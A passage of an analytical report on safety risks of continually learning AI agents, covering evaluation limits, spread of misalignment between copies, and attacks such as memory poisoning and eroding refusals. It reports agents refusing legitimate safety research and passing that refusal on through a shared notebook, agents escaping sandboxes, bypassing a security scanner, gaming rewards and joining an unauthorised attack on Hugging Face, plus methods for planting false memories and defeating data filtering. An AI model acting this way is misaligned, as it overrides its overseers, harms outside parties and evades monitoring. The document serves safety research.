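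A company can test its internal agent more often than it releases products. For example, it could freeze a private copy every week and run two days of automated tests on it. By the formula above, the internal agent would then be at most nine days ahead of the last version with complete test results, even if the public version were six months old.

The slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* point out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a model may adapt to tests it takes repeatedly, especially if it learns from the results. Testing a separate frozen copy prevents the original from learning directly from the test, but the original can still adapt to it if engineers keep adjusting the original until its copies pass.

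The slides suggest some checks that need less compute. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It can perform about as well as a language model used as a monitor, with a fraction of the compute. Another method tests whether a rule holds across situations where it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. According to the slides, nobody has applied these methods to continual learning yet, and they probably wouldn't be enough.

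Testing a blank copy also reveals little about how it will behave after months of new memories. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After deployment, people who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less.

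Finally, a rare trait can pass from version to version without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and testers give each snapshot 1,000 tasks. They have a 90% chance of missing the trait in any one snapshot (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). If they use new tasks each time, there is still a 30% chance that 12 snapshots in a row will pass. If they reuse the same tasks and the trait appears only in particular situations, the chance that every snapshot passes stays close to 90% however many they test. At a million tasks a day, customers would encounter the behaviour about 100 times.

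The usual way to find a fault is to compare a new version with an old one, but this doesn't work when both have the same fault. Two versions are more likely to share a fault if they were built on the same model. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. If Kimi K2.5 had a rare flaw that Cursor's training didn't remove, both products would have it.

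Traits might also pass between models that don't share weights. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra was its first model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising. A supervising model that overlooks a certain kind of bad answer could teach its successor that such answers are acceptable, though there is no public evidence that this happened with Astra. To look for inherited faults, a company could compare its agent with a model from a different family, or search for the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour. The second approach doesn't depend on testers happening to create the rare situation that triggers a fault, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that researchers lack mature methods for tracking such mechanisms while a model learns.

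### Testing how an agent develops

A test at one moment can't cover all this, so Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing the path an agent takes as it learns. They distinguish systems by what holds the learning:

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No adaptation |
| CL1 | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
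| CL2 | An outside store, such as notes or skill files | Across sessions |
| CL3 | The system's own parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions |

An agent can combine several levels. CL1 produces no persistent update, but it can weaken an agent's refusals during a long conversation. Most commercial learning agents are at CL2.

The agent's internal state includes its weights, memories and recent conversation. This state is far too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile of what the agent can do and what it tends to do. Each experience changes the state and may change the profile. The series of profiles is the agent's trajectory. Two copies of one snapshot start with the same profile, but their profiles diverge as they interact with different users.

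Ideally, a developer would test every copy after every update. With 1,000 customers and nightly updates, that means 365,000 tests a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible and suggest two tools instead.

One is a sandbox, a closed environment in which many copies of the agent work through long simulated histories before release. Some histories follow a script, some use simulated users who react to what the agent does, and some let the agent choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning to test the agent. If a company releases every two months and runs 100 simulated histories per release with six tests in each, it would run 3,600 tests a year, about 1% of the number above.

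The other tool is a monitor that predicts an agent's later profile from its current state and likely next experiences. The monitor's developers train it on the sandbox histories. If it predicts that a customer's agent is about to lose its caution, the company can intervene before that happens. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment with such a system. The nearest example it cites is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts a language model's behaviour within a single session.

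Small differences between agents may grow so fast that prediction fails, as happens with the weather. For example, if an unnoticed difference of 0.1% doubled every week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, to roughly 100%, and the forecast would be worthless. Measuring the agent ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks.

An agent may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and ordinary simulated histories may lead to only one of them. If all 100 histories end well, the true failure rate could still be about 3% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), or 30 bad agents among 1,000 customers. That estimate assumes real customers resemble the simulated ones. An attacker won't resemble them, and the agent may behave differently if it can tell it is in a sandbox.

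Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that these problems may be serious, and recommend starting with today's note-keeping agents to find out. They also want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Under a "contractive" update rule, for example, small differences between copies shrink over time. A developer could also stop an agent from learning beyond the period that its monitor can forecast, or pause and reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. These measures would be voluntary and would limit the learning that customers are paying for.

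In some respects, the proposal suits an internal agent better than it suits products. A developer has to follow only one or a few learners instead of thousands, and it can read their memories and work logs without intruding on a customer. But the internal agent's work is harder to simulate, because a sandbox can imitate a customer who wants a refund more easily than six months of original AI research.

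Sandboxes would also lengthen the lead. If simulated time runs six times as fast as real time, a six-month history takes a month to simulate. Adding that month to the tests in the table's first row raises E from one month to two and the average age of the public version from two months to three. The company could avoid the delay by running the sandbox on the previous snapshot, but the results would then apply to a version two months older than the one it is about to sell.

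## How a learning agent inside its developer could cause a catastrophe

An internal agent can work for months between thorough tests, on machines that hold its developer's model weights, training data and safety research. If its behavior drifts during that time, it could do serious harm even if no customer ever uses it, because its work goes into the models that customers will use later. Even without drift, a few people at the company could use a secret, stronger system to gain power.

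### From research work to a harmful successor

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it. Crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them. But thieves could steal an AI model before its release, or employees could misuse it. An agent with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion, perhaps even during training. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before any of their research becomes a product.

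Later that year, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described how a developer could lose control of its agents as they help to build better ones. Each new agent takes over more of the research, and people understand and check less of it. The danger is a "scheming" agent, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such an agent could gather computing power and permissions as the company hands it more of the research. It could do so without malice, because more computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any long project.

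In that scenario the agent may have had the wrong goals from the start. With continual learning, it could also acquire them while it works. Suppose a company has 500 copies of an agent doing AI research, with a shared memory of methods that worked. One copy has to raise the next model's scores before a deadline, but its best candidate models keep failing safety tests. It starts to treat the tests as an obstacle and saves a note recommending a laxer way to run them. Other copies read the note and follow it. Some also write practice tasks and grade answers for the next model, which learns from their work to treat safety tests the same way. The engineers eventually delete the note, but by then the attitude is in the new model's weights. Because the new model scores better, the company gives it more responsibility than the old one had.

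A catastrophe follows only if every step happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of drifting dangerously, the drift has a 1 in 5 chance of spreading before anyone notices, and drift that spreads has a 1 in 10 chance of changing the next model. If that model then has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of the whole chain is 1 in 10,000. But faster learning and more sharing could raise the first three chances together, and doubling each would make a catastrophe eight times as likely.

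The harm in this chain is indirect, which makes it hard to measure. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by about half or more. For example, sabotage that raised the chance from 2% to 3% would increase the expected harm by half.

By August, Anthropic was assessing eight pathways, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* groups in pairs. An agent could weaken safety research, either by making little effort or by deliberately sabotaging it. It could plant flaws in code or training data to benefit later models. It could escape to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine other AI developers or governments. The first four pathways don't require attacking anyone outside the company.

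Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw some of this behaviour in simulations, where frontier models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were staged and high-stakes, and they did not test lasting learning. They are evidence that models can act this way, but we can't use them to estimate how often a model would do so in real work.

### How a rare aim could reach many copies

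In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen, a named respondent to the survey on learning agents, makes the most detailed argument about how misalignment could spread. He thinks this spread is the most plausible way for near-future AI systems to turn consistently against their developers.

His argument starts with an agent that has mostly good motives but picks up a harmful aim in unusual circumstances, for example when someone gives it a very ambitious real-world task. This may happen so rarely that pre-deployment tests miss it. The circumstances may also be absent from tests, because a real project offers more computing power and more people to influence.

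An agent that acquires a harmful aim during use has nothing to hide during the test, because it doesn't have the aim yet. Much of the earlier work on this subject concerns "deceptive alignment", in which an agent has a harmful aim from the start and hides it through training and testing. Because hiding an aim for that long takes considerable skill, Mallen expects the spread of harmful aims during use to become dangerous at a lower level of ability.

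The next premise is that an agent with ambitious, long-term aims has a reason to pass them on to other copies, because the aims are more likely to be achieved if many copies work towards them. An agent that only wants to finish its current task, even by cheating, has no such reason. Finally, copies of an agent can influence one another. They already share code and documents and read the public internet. A more capable agent might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company and tamper with what the others read. Continual learning would add long-term memory and weight updates as channels of influence.

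Behaviour can spread between copies of an agent without any plan, because a copy may continue the behaviour it finds in text it reads. Mallen's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. Grok was in public use, and he attributes the spread to what copies communicated over the internet. The case supports his premise about channels, but the trait was crude and visible to everyone, so it isn't evidence that a concealed aim could spread.

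Companies and Mallen disagree most about how much testing can reveal. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic considers it highly unlikely that a model would misbehave in use in a way that never appeared in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Mythos Preview, accepts that rare misbehaviour could coincide with a good opportunity to do harm. The company expects this to happen seldom, because it sees no reason for rare misbehaviour to be strategic. Mallen thinks it could happen often, since an agent with a long-term aim might wait until it had a good chance of success.

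The premise about long-term aims has the least evidence. Neither the drift experiments described earlier nor the incidents below involved an agent that formed a lasting plan and recruited other copies to it. Bad habits can still spread without a long-term aim, but no agent is working to spread them.

Mallen judged in 2026 that spread leading to consistent hostility was "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable, poor at stealth and weak at long-term planning. He expects those limits to disappear soon. He also warns against taking comfort from earlier deployments in which nothing went wrong, because each new model is more capable than the models used in those deployments.

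He found that most companies ignored the problem in their reports. The system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of loss of control, although OpenAI published much more of the relevant evidence than the other two. Meta did better with Muse Spark by combining its evidence into an overall judgement, but it didn't consider spread.

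Only Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview discussed spread explicitly. Mallen largely agreed with the report's analysis, but Anthropic didn't use it in its overall risk assessment. He wanted the company to treat spread as a separate pathway and to ask whether a model's motives stay stable during months of use. The eight pathways in the August report still don't include spread.

### A refusal in a shared notebook

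The closest known case of spread between internal agents happened at Anthropic during real research. According to secondary accounts of the August risk report, several agents were looking for new ways to draw misbehaviour out of models so that the company could study it, and they recorded their progress in a shared notebook. One agent reasoned that the task amounted to helping models get past safety monitoring. It recognised that the research was legitimate, but decided to refine existing methods instead of searching for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same.

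The automated scores stayed normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow, read the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents. Mowshowitz lists a section of the risk report under the heading "Refusing To Find Innovative Misalignment Techniques", which appears to cover this episode.

These agents were in ordinary internal use. The notebook outlasted each agent's session, so the change persisted in text, though nobody has reported any change to the weights. Reluctance to do something that looked harmful spread among the agents, which is very different from a plan to harm anyone. Even so, one agent departed from its instructions, others copied it through shared memory, and the automated measures missed the change. The result was less effort on safety research, which is the first of Anthropic's eight pathways.

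Because the update was readable, staff could find and delete the entry that started the problem. But they looked for it only because the work had slowed down. If the change had made the agents faster but less careful, staff might not have looked.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

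For example, in an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the agent found a better method. OpenAI had told it to report only on Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the closed environment blocked their access to the internet. This agent spent an hour finding a flaw in the environment, then posted its work publicly.

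In another case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the agent found a way past the scanner. It openly explained what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Because each action could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor the whole sequence of actions in a long task.

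OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. They missed some low-severity cases, including one in which the model, without a good reason, connected to its user's other machines and tried to connect to colleagues' machines. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

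OpenAI reports no lasting learning by this model. The agent was persistent only in that it did not give up, and any lessons that outlasted a session came from engineers retraining it. The episode supports Mallen's premise that tests before use can miss behaviour that appears in real work. But the model was trying too hard to finish its assigned tasks, and OpenAI does not describe it as having any long-term aim of its own.

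### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, between the 11th and the 13th, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

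This was an evaluation rather than ordinary internal use, but OpenAI was testing its own agents, so the failure began inside the company even though the harm occurred outside it. The message board served as a shared memory during the evaluation. It isn't clear that the agents kept anything they learned from it, so the case shows coordination between copies more than continual learning.

This case is relevant to spread because hundreds of copies joined in something their developer had forbidden, for a goal as narrow as a test score. A company therefore can't count on disagreement between copies to expose a bad plan.

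The case also suggests that an agent could damage later models by accident. Mowshowitz writes that the failures at OpenAI leading up to the attack mostly caused incidental harm, including accidental corruption of the company's training pipeline. He argues that Anthropic's pathways are too narrow because they cover misaligned actions but not honest mistakes, and careless changes to a training pipeline can affect the next model as much as deliberate ones.

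### What happens when an agent learns to cheat

None of the incidents so far involved an agent whose weights changed while it worked. The nearest evidence comes from a training experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real practice environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, which caused a lasting change in its weights. They then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another model simulating the computer systems.

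The trained model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Neither the version without this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved as much.

Mowshowitz describes what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that the model still looked fairly well behaved when nothing in a task suggested a reward or a grader. So the damage was broad but not universal. That exception would rarely apply to an internal research agent, though, because nearly all of its work ends in a score.

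Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, but such flaws also occur by accident. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its practice environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A learning agent's ordinary work isn't designed for training, so it probably rewards cheating at least as often as environments that specialists built for that purpose.

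### Anthropic's rising estimate of the risk

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour four times in 2026: in its February risk report, its April update on Mythos Preview, its June system card for Mythos 5, and its August risk report.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
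| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, after a correction to a summary that had given "low" |
| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In March, METR (2026) reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That reassurance is not available for a model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2.

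The move to "low" in August reflected uncertainty more than a newly discovered fault. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz disagreed and leaned towards "medium". The terms have no strict definitions, so the direction of change is more informative than the label. In a passage about Model 2 quoted by Axios, Anthropic also says it has less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability.

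Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to check the draft report against internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, finished after 24 minutes, described the section as largely faithful but made three criticisms. The first was that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a system for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, letting some evaluations leak into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had withheld an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about alignment. The company called the criticisms fair and published them. The second matters for the main chain because it means material can reach a later model even when the company intends to keep it out.

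### Whether the developer can contain its own agent

Internal use has safety advantages. It involves fewer users than a public product, and the developer can log everything those users do, can stop or restore an agent, and doesn't have to serve anonymous attackers. The disclosed lapses show how far each advantage held in practice.

An internal deployment can have more users than the term suggests. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models through platforms for collecting human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on that traffic, around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, many with inadequate screening, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The company had not considered these platforms as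 a risk in its February report, and has since raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk in February from "very low" to "low".

A few contractors also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Both lapses involved misuse by people rather than an agent that learned or drifted, but they weaken the claim that a developer always knows who is using its internal systems.

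An internal agent can also get heavy use from few users. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues that external use carries less misalignment risk than internal use, partly because there is less of it and partly because customers use the models more conservatively.

Logs let Anthropic check for misuse after it discovered the missing filters. It had a model read every message people had sent during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the traffic had bypassed the company's normal review for eleven months, and Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps existed.

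Anthropic's regular monitoring of internal agents has limits too. According to Mowshowitz's description in August, models check large amounts of the agents' work and reasoning, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. A second stage of automated review reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases.

Monitoring had not covered most evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three such tests. These cases count as trusted-partner access because the firms were running the models, and nobody reported lasting learning. Anthropic found them only in a large review of past tests, which it began after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 occasions when a model had unintended internet access. Anthropic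 has since added monitors that can block an action in real time and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

The company's main argument about detection is statistical. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains it, an agent that tries to cause harm will probably try more than once, many of its attempts will be visible to monitors, and staff will detect at least one and fix the problem. If a monitor has a one-in-five chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it catches at least one of ten attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

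That is good protection when the company can undo the earlier attempts, as it can with bad code. It is much weaker when a single success can't be undone, because the first attempt has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. Anthropic makes the argument only for reversible harms and relies on other safeguards against escape. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies that share a memory may not be. An agent that learns may also become harder to oversee the longer it works.

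Companies have successfully paused models or restored earlier copies when they noticed a problem. OpenAI paused its long-running model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. Anthropic also began with limited internal use of Model 2, in better-controlled parts of the company. However, the review before this was short and relied mostly on evidence from older versions of the model, as any review of an agent that never stops learning would.

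Pausing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already produced. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work its model posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of those entries during an outside firm's evaluation. One company's internal agent had soon influenced another company's model, although both companies would have preferred to control what their agents read and wrote. The method was harmless, but if an internal agent had planted a flaw in training data, restoring an earlier version of the agent would not remove the flaw from the models since trained on that data.

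In the known cases, the advantages of internal use were enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they depended on someone noticing the problem. An outside tip exposed the contractors, and another company's disclosure led Anthropic to find the three breaches. A developer that works in greater secrecy would get fewer of these outside warnings.

### A few people with a secret, stronger system

The second chain, the other scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, starts with the few people who control a company's internal system. The system is far ahead of anything the public has seen, and they can use it to build up economic or political power without anyone outside knowing that there is anything to resist. Apollo warns that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. METR had raised the same concern more briefly, arguing that society probably doesn't want a handful of people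 deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful AI.

People inside the developer can misuse an agent that works exactly as they intend, so aligning it better with them does not help. Monitoring also helps less, because the people who run the monitors may be the ones misusing the agent. A plot against a government usually needs many participants, any of whom might refuse or talk. If agents do most of the work, a small group needs help from fewer people.

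An agent that refused improper orders would restore some of that protection, but companies want their research agents to follow instructions. The refusal in Anthropic's notebook looked like a fault because the work was legitimate, but the same willingness to refuse would be valuable if the work were an attempt to seize power. Staff with versions that comply with any request would not face such refusals.

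Apollo distinguishes AI systems open to the whole company, to selected teams, or only to a few leaders. Restricting access to a few leaders reduces the danger from contractors, thieves and careless employees, but it also leaves the fewest people who could notice if those leaders abused the system.

Continual learning could make this chain more dangerous in two ways. First, the internal lead can grow every month without a new training run that employees or suppliers might notice. Second, an agent that learns from the approval of a few executives could gradually come to serve their interests over the company's or the public's. This second point is an inference from experiments in which agents learned to please customers, and nobody has tested it with executives.

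In Apollo's own example, which doesn't require the agent to learn, an employee who controls an agent's standing instructions could tell it always to act in that employee's interest. A mild case occurred in a public product when someone at xAI reportedly instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This shows how one person inside a company can bias a system that many people rely on, though it was far from a seizure of power.

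Anthropic warned in its February report that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. In its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic gives the example of an authoritarian regime that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turns it into military and surveillance power. Anthropic calls effects on this scale at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do in research.

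It did not think that point had arrived. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A lead as small as Model 2's would also give a group inside the company little power over anyone else. There is no public evidence that a developer's leaders have tried to use a secret model in this way, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

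A successful attempt might not count as a catastrophe under California's law, because a small group could take control of a government without causing the casualties or damage that the law's definition requires. Anthropic's definition fits this danger better, because it includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Apollo recommends an internal oversight board, access levels based on need, and regular disclosure to selected government agencies. A board is useful against a rogue employee, but a chief executive who appoints its members could probably bypass it. Disclosure to outsiders is a stronger check on leaders. METR also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report what regulators don't know to ask about. An independent trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so as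 of August 2026.

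## How a learning agent in public use could cause a catastrophe

Everyone who uses a released learning agent also helps to train it. Most customers teach it ordinary things about their work, but a malicious customer could teach it something dangerous, and an outsider could insert false material into its memory. Thousands of honest customers with similar jobs could also teach their agents the same bad habit, which might cause no trouble until all the agents fail at once.

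### Teaching an agent what its developer left out

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protection survives when someone retrains the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one on questions about a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, but no worse on unrelated subjects.

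The researchers then retrained the models on biology papers of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit-breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

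An agent with a memory can get around filtering without retraining. When O'Brien's team gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used the passage well. An agent that keeps notes could save such a passage and consult it in every later session. Circuit-breaking stopped models from using the passages, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. An agent that both keeps notes and updates its weights would be exposed to both in ordinary use.

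Filtering protects the weights only because a model needs a lot of training to learn what was filtered out, and an agent that learns more efficiently needs less. A user who pasted in 10,000 tokens per session would need about 30,000 sessions to supply as much text as O'Brien's team used. If the agent learned a hundred times as efficiently, the user would need only about 300.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a malicious user could also hide what they are teaching the agent by spreading it over many messages. A company that lets customers retrain a model can check the whole data set before training starts, but a learning agent receives the material one message at a time, and a single message about growing bacteria looks like a homework question.

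Spreading the lesson over more messages gives the attacker more chances to get caught. If a filter flags 1% of harmful messages, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But if it also flags 1% of harmless biology questions, it will flag nearly every student who asks 300 of them. To tell attackers from students, the provider then has to examine either the account's whole history or what the agent has retained, and retained information is much easier to examine if the agent learns through text.

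### How strong the filtering result is

Later findings differ on how much protection filtering gives. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights in O'Brien's filtered model, which left its answers unchanged but altered how quickly training could change it. The rescaling needed no extra data and very little computing. After 293 training updates, the rescaled model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5%.

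Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their results are less clear on questions outside the training set, where the rescaled model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, though with only three runs of each the difference could be chance. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien's. Still, it shows that a developer can't treat slow relearning in one test as a guarantee.

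*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough for a filtered model with about a billion weights to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Training the model against medical text at regular intervals during its original training raised the requirement twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only the length of 15 or 20 books and about 0.01% of the original training text.

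Glarou and Jaggi's figures are far smaller than O'Brien's 300 million tokens, but they aren't directly comparable because the models and tests were different. All three studies used ordinary training methods, and none tested an agent that learns on the job. The claim that continual learning will weaken filtering is therefore still an inference, though a strong one.

### Wearing down refusals

An agent may already know enough to fulfill many dangerous requests, so it could enable harm simply by learning to stop refusing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imagined coding assistant that learns from legitimate users to refuse less. An attacker could speed this up by imitating those users. In a similar example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, someone asks for help with chemistry through a series of harmless-looking lessons that gradually change what the agent is willing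 to discuss.

Both scenarios are hypothetical. The nearest measurements come from cases where a model is retrained once on examples of helpful answers, as developers ordinarily do. In a test described in *DataShield* (2026), researchers removed the 20% of examples most likely to damage safety and retrained on the rest. In one case, a Llama 3 model then complied with 60% of harmful requests, up from 12.75%. The effect depends heavily on the model and the data. With a different set of examples, Llama 3 showed no obvious decline even without filtering, while Qwen2.5 became much less safe.

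A malicious user needs only one copy of the agent to cooperate, so having each user's agent learn separately offers little protection. But a user whose agent knows the facts and no longer refuses is still far from having a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues note that their questions test factual knowledge, while real harm may require other abilities, and that a person who can give an agent a document can also read it. The danger comes from an agent that can do more with the document than the user could, for example by planning experiments and correcting the user's mistakes. None of these experiments measured that ability, and O'Brien's models were too weak to show it.

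### False memories

An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent if the agent reads documents from outside. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to make an assistant save a false fact about its user by adding text to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents that the user might ask it to read. For example, an assistant might save a note that the user always wants exported files sent to an outside address, which belongs to the attacker. If the user asks it to export the payroll weeks later, it could send the attacker a copy.

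For this to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, find it again in a later session, and act on it. The researchers tested each step on six models, using 700 combinations of document and false memory. These are the results for memories meant to change what an agent does, before any added defence:

| Step | Lowest and highest rates among the six models |
|---|---|
| Saves the false memory with its own memory tool | 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4) |
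| Finds it during a related task | 94% to 98% |
| Acts on it during a related task, once found | 60% to 89% |
| All steps, related task | 3% to 66% |
| All steps, unrelated task | 0% to 5% |

The attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask for later. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on live products, and the false memory was saved in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. They picked attacks that had already worked, so these results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

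How a product handles memory makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers arranged its documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does. Some earlier studies exaggerated the danger by testing in conditions that favoured the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one attack for working only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which any system that deletes duplicates would prevent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an attack with a reported success rate above 70% on most data sets.

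Defences help some models more than others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic procedure to write better warnings into the assistant's instructions, which cut the share of false memories saved to 6.2% or less on every model. When they let the attacker adapt to the new instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 still saved no false memories. But the rate for memories meant to change an assistant's conversation rose again on two other models, to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and 64.6% on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Scanning documents before the assistant reads them also looked promising.

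According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that save and look up memories more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to corrupt. Making agents save less would therefore reduce the risk of corruption but make them worse at long tasks.

### From one user's memory to everyone's

A false memory in one user's store harms that user and perhaps their employer. It can reach other people only through something they share. Skill files are one route, since colleagues often pass useful ones around, and *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found them more vulnerable overall than memories or the current conversation. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that corrupted memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Material from other agents or tools did more damage than material from the user.

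*Memory Contagion* (2026) is the closest test of a fault passing through a shared store. In it, an evaluator with a bias, such as a preference for long answers, scores agents' experiences, which the agents then save. A later agent with an unbiased evaluator reads those experiences and picks up the same bias. The researchers detected this effect when 20% of the stored experiences carried the bias, but not in every system they tried.

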